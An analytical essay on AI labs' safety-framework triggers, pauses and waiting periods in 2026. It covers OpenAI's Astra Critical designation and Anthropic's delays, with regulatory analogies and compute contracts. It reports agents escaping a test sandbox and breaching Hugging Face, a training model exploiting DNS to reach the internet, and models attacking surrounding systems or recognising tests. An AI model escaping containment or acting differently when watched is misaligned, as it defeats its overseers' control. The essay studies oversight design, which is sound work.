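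Anthropic was less well prepared for the next level. In 2023 it had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, including "warning sign evaluations" to detect when a model was getting close. According to Obsolete, the policy in force when Opus 4 came out had high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed evaluations. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections, but outsiders could have assessed that claim more easily if the company had published the evaluations first.

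### What OpenAI had promised at the Critical level

OpenAI's promise about its highest danger level, Critical, changed between the two versions of its framework. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), if a model had reached Critical or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would develop it further only if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to High, the level below. Work to improve safety could continue even without those safeguards.

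The 2023 document includes a hypothetical case close to what later happened. In it, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. The company stops training and developing the model until safeguards are in place. An independent auditor checks the safeguards if OpenAI can find a qualified one. The document also describes pausing as a last resort.

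The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, this wording would have let work resume once the company had specified those measures, even if it had not implemented them, but another passage required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development. The larger problem was that no Critical standard existed. The framework listed security controls only for High models, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. The 2025 version also dropped the explicit exemption for safety work and left outside testing of safeguards to the company's judgement.

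OpenAI also made the threshold easier to reach. In 2023, a model could count as Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025, it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems." Under both versions, a model could also qualify by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

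OpenAI's release rule became more permissive. The 2023 version barred the release of any model whose remaining risk was above Medium. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing models it judged to be high risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

### Astra between 7 August and 3 September

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a new model it was preparing for release, was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says Astra took no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which began when agents broke out of a test environment.

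| Date in 2026 | What happened | What was on hold | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that did |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations, some Astra training, work on products |
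| 28 August | The large run restarted | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, under new requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI designated Astra as Critical | General access to its most advanced cyber abilities | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing Astra | The same access | Release to selected customers, then more widely |

The new controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also notified the White House, which said the company had done so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

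OpenAI gave slightly different reasons for the two-week pause at different times. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) linked the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. The same day, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the attack to harden its systems. The pause may therefore have had little to do with the Critical threshold. The threshold clearly did lead to the restrictions of 7 August and to a new requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools, beyond training and evaluation.

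By September, there was strong evidence of Astra's abilities. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In a separate test on known vulnerabilities, it found and exploited two new ones.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

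OpenAI says it slowed down as the framework required and resumed once its safeguards were good enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety and alignment.

Whether that is right depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI can argue that it had already specified and installed the necessary safeguards, leaving nothing to halt. If it began when OpenAI forecast that a model might be Critical, the company should have stopped developing Astra by 7 August, but some training continued while it was still strengthening the safeguards. The 2025 text is unclear. It requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but makes the halt depend on the capability itself.

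OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it designated Astra. Evidence was still coming in during August, and nothing indicates that the company delayed the designation on purpose. But a company that chooses when to make the designation can finish its safeguards first and so never have to halt. A deadline would prevent this. For example, a framework could treat a model as Critical if the company has not ruled out that classification within 14 days.

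Some critics thought OpenAI should have halted even earlier. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who thought a model involved in the July attack looked Critical under the framework. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading of the framework, but said the requirement for exploits "of all severity levels" was open to dispute because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

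OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions about the level. It later said that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that Astra was the first it had rated as Critical. This implies that it also placed the unreleased model in the July attack below Critical. The critics seem to have a stronger case under the alternative condition, which covers novel attacks carried out from start to finish, because the agents chose and broke into an outside company on their own. OpenAI could still reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened target.

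Nolan also describes an earlier dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed these only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Those words appear in the 2025 framework's description of the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. A framework that describes a danger in one column and the response in another needs to state the same conditions in both.

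Other observers were more positive about the August pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a good sign and a possible guide for later cases, according to Axios. She thinks pacing means companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not that they delay for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a safety nonprofit, thought the effort was legitimate but expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and how hard it was to verify alignment internally.

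OpenAI responded to its trigger with a partial restriction instead of the halt it had written down. That may have been the better choice, because a strict halt on 7 August could have stopped the training that made Astra refuse harmful requests more often, and the evidence that Astra was Critical was still incomplete. The choice would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had kept the 2023 exemption for safety work.

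Writing the Critical standard on time would also have helped. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and two weeks later it designated Astra using the 2025 threshold. The company had good reason to fill the gap, but when a company writes a standard while a model is waiting, outsiders can't tell whether it wrote the standard to fit its safeguards.

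### Who declares the line crossed, and who can overrule them

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, but only the board itself can reverse them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives them some chance to object. But the framework sets no penalty for the chief executive if he rejects the group's advice, so he has less to lose by overruling it than by using the kind of escape clause economists recommend.

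A company could make it easier to start a hold than to end one. Suppose the advisory group, the chief executive and the board committee could each start a hold, but all three had to agree to end it. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, all three would do so only 0.1 percent of the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because the chief executive chooses the advisory group and all three rely on the same test results. The company would also hold back more safe models. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly stopping a safe model, at least one would do so 27 percent of the time.

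Swiss regulators had to act outside a numerical trigger in March 2023, when Credit Suisse was failing. The bank had issued bonds that it could write off to absorb losses in a crisis. Under one automatic trigger, bondholders would lose their money if the bank's capital fell below a set share of its risk-weighted assets, 7 percent for many of the bonds. The ratio was about 14 percent at the end of 2022, so the bank looked safe by this measure. But the ratio did not measure whether the bank could raise money as fast as customers withdrew it, and by March it could not.

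The bonds also had a clause covering a "viability event", such as the bank needing extraordinary public support to survive. On 19 March, UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion Swiss francs. The regulator, FINMA, relied on this clause and an emergency government ordinance to order Credit Suisse to write off bonds worth about 16 billion francs. Credit Suisse's shareholders received shares in UBS, although shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

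In October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off was unlawful. It found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements at the time, that the public support the bank received was not a viability event, and that the emergency ordinance was not a sufficient legal basis for the write-off. FINMA said it would appeal.

An AI threshold could miss a danger in the same way, so a framework should give someone the power to act before a model reaches the threshold. The ruling shows that this power also needs careful wording. The ruling came two and a half years after the order, when Credit Suisse no longer existed. Because a wrongful hold is easier to undo than a wrongful release, a framework can give officials broad power to hold a model below the threshold and much narrower power to release one above it.

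### What evidence lets work resume

OpenAI's monitoring procedure, described in its August post, has a good rule for short pauses. After a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore enough for a pause, and nobody has to prove that the model did something wrong. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so the activity could continue for up to an hour after detection.

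A response within an hour would have been fast enough in the July attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the attack's records through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers.

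OpenAI published no comparable test for restarting its largest training run. It said it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. A company can more easily check that a safeguard is installed than that it works, but the risk depends on whether it works.

For Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten of them would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers that look for misuse, so the chance of a successful attack should be lower. The framework calls for each safeguard to have a required level of effectiveness, but the September post gives only the results. Readers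 can't tell whether 91.5 percent met the requirement, or by how much.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems when given very difficult tasks, as its agents had in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although Astra may have recognised some of the tests, as models often can. A stronger condition for resuming would set the tests and pass marks before the hold begins and require an outsider to run some of the tests.

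### Which of the later pauses came from a written trigger

Several other pauses followed in 2026, and written triggers explain them less well than fresh decisions do.

In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The August procedure covered a run like this one, but OpenAI went much further by suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI presents this as a choice that put it at a competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. No published rule required a pause that broad, so it was mainly a new decision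 in response to incidents.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company halted the rollout in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI later said that it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Its framework already barred the release of a highly capable model without sufficient safeguards, so a written rule may have required the hold. But the rule set no numerical threshold for sufficient safeguards, and managers had to judge whether the model was safe enough.

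Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, until January, was the clearest case of discretion. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said it was not a response to any incident or specific concern, WPXI reported. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had instead raised the standards it required before training. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

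In the meantime, the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. By then it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Research and development continued on a smaller scale, and the company had delayed some launches and the full internal deployment of an advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

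In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after they began trading, though a share price can move for many reasons in one day.

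A fresh decision started the delay, but Amodei attached a condition to its end. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security by January. This works like a weak hold trigger. It has a review date but no published measure of success, and Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied.

| Pause in 2026 | Written trigger | Fresh decision |
|---|---|---|
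| Astra, 7 August | Yes: possible Critical capability | How much work to stop |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, disclosed 18 August | Partly: possible Critical capability, by one of OpenAI's accounts | Mainly a response to the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's September pause | For the affected run only | Suspending its most capable models generally |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | A general rule that safeguards must be sufficient | Whether they were |
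| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None known | The whole delay |

These cases are some evidence against the view that companies never slow down unless a rule forces them to. But most followed months of embarrassing incidents, with the public and governments watching. They are weaker evidence of how managers would behave if a test found a danger that nobody outside the company knew about, which is when a written trigger would matter most.

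### How assessors score halt commitments

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion could have reached 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was that frameworks didn't specify capability thresholds for pausing development.

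This looks less favourable than METR's count, in which eight of twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting development, probably because a company can describe when it would halt without giving a threshold precise enough to apply. OpenAI's 2025 framework tied a halt to a named capability, but people still disagreed about whether its models had reached that level in July and whether the company had to stop in August.

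Assessors could test a framework more severely by giving several people the same imagined case, such as the Astra evidence of 7 August, and asking each what the company must do. If careful readers can't agree on which training runs have to stop that day, the company will have to decide afresh when the real case comes.

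## Triggers that let a release or a research step go ahead

If the people in charge of a hold trigger can't agree, or haven't finished their tests, the step doesn't go ahead. Under a release trigger, the step goes ahead by default, so anyone who wants to stop it needs the authority, enough evidence, and time to act. If a review panel fails to reach a decision on one model in five, for example, the company would keep all of those models back under a hold trigger but release them all under a release trigger, even with the same panel and evidence.

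People sometimes have a good reason to want a set date after which a release or research step can go ahead. Reviewers usually get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something harmless, so an open-ended review tends to drag on. A date limits the delay and helps the developer plan.

### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a waiting period for each new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training such a model, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff may still use it for safety and security work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei presents this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

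Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him. An agency could lengthen it substantially, and safety, security and alignment work would probably get narrow exceptions. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop of AI systems helping to build better ones. There are signs that the loop is already running. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI doing AI research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

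A rule like this needs a definite starting point, and "after training" is vague because developers save many versions of a model and keep training it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published less than three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, proposed starting the waiting period when the developer files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer couldn't backdate the wait or swap in a different model afterwards. Until the wait ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The minimum wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems appear only in long tasks or when many copies of a model work together.

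The developer could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule also stopped training, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better training methods would pile up unused. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early for one specific incident. A standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

An exemption for safety work is harder to police than one for a named emergency. A model that finds security holes in a training cluster may also make the cluster run faster, and tools for monitoring a model can help engineers improve it. Companies could at least log what the model does under the exemption so an evaluator can check it later.

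Another problem is deciding which models a waiting period should cover. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that Anthropic has circulated sample legislation defining a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1 percent of what the leading models now take. A waiting period tied to that definition alone would delay work with many models that are no better than existing ones. annawang would instead cover a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and would exempt models below a minimum level of capability.

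The wait slows research by less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In this model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because researchers kept using the best AI system already in use, which was only slightly less capable.

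The rule's 60-day wait slows a company most when a new model is a big jump over the last one, which is also when people would most want time to study it. If the new model would let researchers work 20 percent faster, they spend 60 days on work that would have taken 50 days with it, so the wait sets them back 10 days. If the new model would triple their speed, the same wait sets them back 40 days.

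Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. Their figures come from a single model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days deserves little weight. Besides delaying superintelligence, the wait would give evaluators a fixed time with each model before it starts to shape the next one.

Freedom Bunker objects that 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any American company's lead. But a company could still sell its model during the proposed wait and would only be barred from using it to improve its successors, and a law would bind American rivals equally. The objection is stronger for the lead over Chinese developers, whom the law wouldn't bind. Other critics oppose letting the next step go ahead by default after a wait of any length. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg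 Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

### What happens on the last day

A waiting period can end automatically, end unless a reviewer extends it, or continue until a reviewer approves the step. The choice matters a lot when the review goes badly, but makes no difference when the reviewer finishes early and finds nothing.

| How the period ends | The reviewer is slow | The reviewer finds something on the last day |
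|---|---|---|
| It lapses by itself | The step goes ahead | The step goes ahead unless the company chooses to stop |
| It lapses unless extended | The step goes ahead unless the reviewer extends in time | The reviewer can extend, if the rule allows it on that evidence |
| It ends only on approval | The step waits | The reviewer withholds approval |

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period gives staff time to look for problems, but it ends automatically. If they found one on day 13, keeping the model out of capability research on day 15 would require a new decision or a separate hold trigger.

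Amodei's proposed law would give an agency more power, but a statute should specify whether the agency can lengthen the standard waiting period for every model, perhaps from 60 days to 120, or extend it for one model that looks dangerous. The first power requires a general judgement about how long reviews take, while the second requires evidence about a particular model at short notice. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. An agency with that power could stop a dangerous model even if it couldn't extend the wait.

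The grounds for extending a review period matter as much as the power to extend it. If a reviewer can extend without giving a reason, an overloaded office will do so nearly every time, and companies will in effect need approval. If the reviewer must first show that the model is dangerous, a slow reviewer will have no evidence, and the period will lapse as if the power didn't exist. A reasonable compromise is to allow one short extension for unfinished tests and require evidence of harm for anything longer.

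Suppose reviewers finish 80 of 100 model reviews on time and 20 late, and one model in ten is dangerous in each group. A rule that requires approval would delay all 20 late cases, 18 of them harmless. A rule that lets models go ahead once the review period ends would allow all 20, including two dangerous ones. Requiring approval is better if one dangerous model does more than ten times as much harm as one delay. That is probably true for a model that can't be withdrawn, but it may not be for two more weeks of internal research that the company could stop at any time.

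Requiring approval also gives the reviewer power to obstruct. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. An official who wants a favour or dislikes a company can block a step that needs approval by doing nothing. If the step can go ahead by default once the review period ends, he has to act openly and give reasons to stop it.

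### Laws under which silence is permission

American regulators have used each kind of ending for decades. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the antitrust agencies do nothing, the companies may close the deal. The agencies can instead demand more documents, as they do for a few percent of deals. The wait then generally lasts until 30 days after the companies comply. To stop a merger after that, the government has to go to court.

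The merger rule handles a slow reviewer fairly well because companies that are slow to hand over documents lengthen their own wait. An AI developer facing a fixed 60-day review would instead have an incentive to answer questions slowly until the time ran out.

From the late 1970s, an American company that wanted to make a new chemical gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice and could generally start if the agency took no action. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed, and that only about 15 percent of the notices included any health or safety test data. A company has little reason to produce data that might prompt the agency to act if it can start without them.

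Before 2016, the default let chemicals through with little evidence. Congress reversed it that year, and a company now has to wait until the EPA makes a finding on the chemical's risk. The same auditor found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the agency met its 90-day deadline less than 10 percent of the time between 2017 and 2022. A country that required approval for AI models would probably get the same backlog unless it had enough skilled reviewers before the rule took effect.

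President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government review AI models but gives it no power to refuse their release. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. The review applies only to models that reach a level of cyber capability set by a classified benchmark.

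The order rules out mandatory licensing and pre-clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The government therefore can't approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. The 30 days limit how long evaluators have, but they don't set a minimum wait for the company. A developer can launch on day 31 even if the evaluators haven't finished, or on day 1 if it never opted in. If evaluators found a serious flaw on day 29, they could only warn the company, though few companies would want to ignore a warning from the National Security Agency.

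OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for more than the order's voluntary submissions. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release on the day it responded to the order. The article also notes that such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to block deployments with a significant risk of catastrophe, subject to safeguards against misuse of that power. Under either proposal, the outcome of a slow review would depend on whether the developer may launch when the deadline passes, a detail that drafters could easily leave until late.

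Elsewhere, American policy in 2026 has moved towards penalising officials for failing to respond. According to Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*, the Federal Communications Commission plans to propose giving states and cities four months to act on applications for wired telecoms projects. If they missed the deadline, the commission would presume that they had "effectively prohibited" the service. The presumption wouldn't grant the permit, but it would help an applicant to challenge the delay.

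Congress went further on 1 December, when it passed a permitting act with deadlines for many federal decisions. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* describes a right to sue over certain energy permits more than 60 days late, if the delay is part of a pattern of unequal treatment. The act also bars agencies from revoking permits for fully authorised projects except in six situations, such as when new evidence shows urgent and substantial harm. The agency must prove that an exception applies.

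Protecting a permit makes sense for a pipeline, because its owner has to spend money before earning any back. The same protection would be a poor fit for an AI model that was permitted only because the reviewer didn't respond by a deadline. Perhaps nobody would have examined the model closely by then, and the government would bear the burden of proof when it tried to correct the mistake. If a law treats silence as permission, it should make that permission easier to withdraw than one a reviewer granted.

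### xAI's promises to publish older models

A promise to publish model weights on a schedule gives up more flexibility than any waiting period, because a company can't recall weights after publishing them. Elon Musk has made several such promises for xAI's Grok models.

| Model | Promise | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 11 March 2024: "this week" | 17 March 2024 |
| Grok 2 | February 2025: once Grok 3 was mature and stable, probably within a few months | 23 August 2025 |
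| Grok 2 | Early August 2025: the following week | 23 August 2025 |

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would publish each version's weights once the next version was fully out. This release trigger is loose because xAI decides when the newer model is "stable". Grok 2's weights came out about six months later, several days after the week in August that Musk had named. That day, he promised Grok 3's weights in about six months, which meant late February 2026. Anyone citing that promise should check whether and when the weights appeared.

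Being late did some harm to xAI's reputation for punctuality, but it left the company free to decide whether to publish, and publishing can't be undone. xAI distributed Grok-1 through BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was soon no central copy to take down. Meta had already faced the same problem. In early 2023 it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests did not undo the leak.

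The developer also cannot rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A licence can still forbid some uses, such as using Grok 2 to train other large models, but it deters only people who worry about a lawsuit.

A company that commits to a fixed publication date gives up the option to refuse if new evidence shows that the model is dangerous. Suppose that publishing an old model does good worth 2, and that there is a 3 percent chance that researchers will discover, before the date, a use for it that would cause a loss of 100. The expected value for a company bound to publish is 2 − 0.03 × 100 = −1. If the company could refuse after such a discovery, the expected value would be 0.97 × 2 = 1.94, so fixing the date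 gives up 2.94 in option value. If the discovery comes after the date, a company can still switch off a model that it only hosts, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

The case for publishing the weights of older models is that outside researchers can study a large model closely, and that the release is usually harmless by then because anyone who wants to misuse the model can often find a better one elsewhere. Both points were probably true of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after its launch. But a schedule based on age will come to cover more capable models. If OpenAI had promised to publish every model's weights a year after launch, which it has not, it would have to release those of Astra, its first model at the Critical level, in September 2027. The schedule should at least have a capability limit that excludes any model that has reached a dangerous threshold.

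### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero has more experience than any AI company with fixed deadlines for irreversible releases. Since 2014, this team of security researchers has looked for unknown flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. It reports each flaw privately to the maker and normally publishes the details after 90 days, even if the maker hasn't fixed the flaw. Attackers can read the details too, so publication can't be undone.

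Before setting a fixed deadline, Google's researchers let software makers fix flaws on their own schedule. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, while users remained exposed to any attacker who found the same flaw. The deadline also spared the team from negotiating over every bug. Kydland and Prescott's argument about expectations applies almost exactly. If software makers believed that Google would wait whenever they were late, they would have less reason to be on time.

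In January 2015, Google kept to its deadline and published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft publicly complained that the decision felt less like principle and more like a "gotcha". The next month, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for a company that says before the deadline that it will release a fix on a specific day within that period. It also moved deadlines that fall on a weekend or an American public holiday to the next working day.

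When Google made the change, it reported that makers had fixed 154 flaws so far, 85 percent of them within 90 days. For the 73 flaws reported and fixed since 1 October 2014, the figure was 95 percent. The second figure is biased in the policy's favor, because the count couldn't yet include any flaw reported after 1 October that took more than 135 days to fix.

This problem affects later figures less, and they are still high. In January 2020, the team said 97.7 percent of flaws were fixed under its deadline. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under the standard deadline, and makers fixed 351 of them. Their average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52, and in 2021 only one flaw passed its deadline without a fix. Other things, including automatic updates, also improved over those years, so the deadline doesn't account for all of the progress.

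The deadline held partly because the team rarely made exceptions. By mid-2019 it had granted only two longer extensions. Apple got 145 days for a set of flaws that required it to redesign part of its operating systems. Makers of chips and software got 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most modern processors. The team has been more willing to change the rules around the deadline. Since 2021, if a maker fixes a flaw in time, Project Zero has waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw.

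An AI reviewer could use the same kind of grace period. To get up to 14 extra days, the reviewer would have to list the unfinished tests and name a completion date before the waiting period ended. This would help a reviewer who was nearly finished without rewarding one who had hardly started.

But whether the deadline works depends on who suffers when it passes. A software maker that misses Project Zero's date faces angry customers, and it is also the party that can write the fix. When a waiting period for an AI model runs out, the developer can go ahead, so it gains from a late review. The pressure falls on the reviewer, who may lack the documents or computing power to finish, both of which the developer controls. Fixed dates are therefore likely to work better as deadlines for AI developers than for the people checking them. For example, a developer could be required to deliver test results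 by a set date or lose the use of a model.

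## Contracts that commit a company to more computing power

An AI company can usually rewrite its own safety framework, but it can't get out of a contract to buy computing power unless the seller agrees or the contract allows it. These contracts work much like release triggers. When a date arrives or a data centre is ready, the company gets more capacity and owes more money, without anyone deciding again whether to expand. This makes holding back more expensive, though the contract doesn't require the company to train a more dangerous model. Companies sign these contracts years before they know what their models will be able to do.

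### Capacity that a company must pay for anyway

Under a purchase commitment, the buyer pays for a set amount of capacity even if it goes unused. OpenAI made several of the largest commitments in late 2025. It agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years starting in 2027, an additional $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft, and $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon over seven years.

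Ordinary measures of debt don't capture these promises. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt in June 2026 and quarterly capital expenditure of just $46 million. A company that rents its computers can have figures like these even if it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic has had to disclose more because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in commitments, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic expects to pay perhaps $150 billion to $175 billion more under arrangements without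 fixed sums.

Anthropic's computing commitments are not all equally binding. Reuters put an earlier total at $518 billion or more, with about 80 percent non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, all owed "regardless of actual usage".

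Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

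A company can keep more flexibility by renting computing power for shorter periods, but it pays more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that this costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. That spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

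An exit clause is another way to keep some flexibility. Anthropic's earlier contract with SpaceX was for $1.25 billion of computing a month through May 2029, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, an investment site. If Anthropic had given notice, it would have owed about $3.75 billion more instead of as much as $45 billion. The companies have since enlarged the contract to up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

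### Investment paid out as capacity is built

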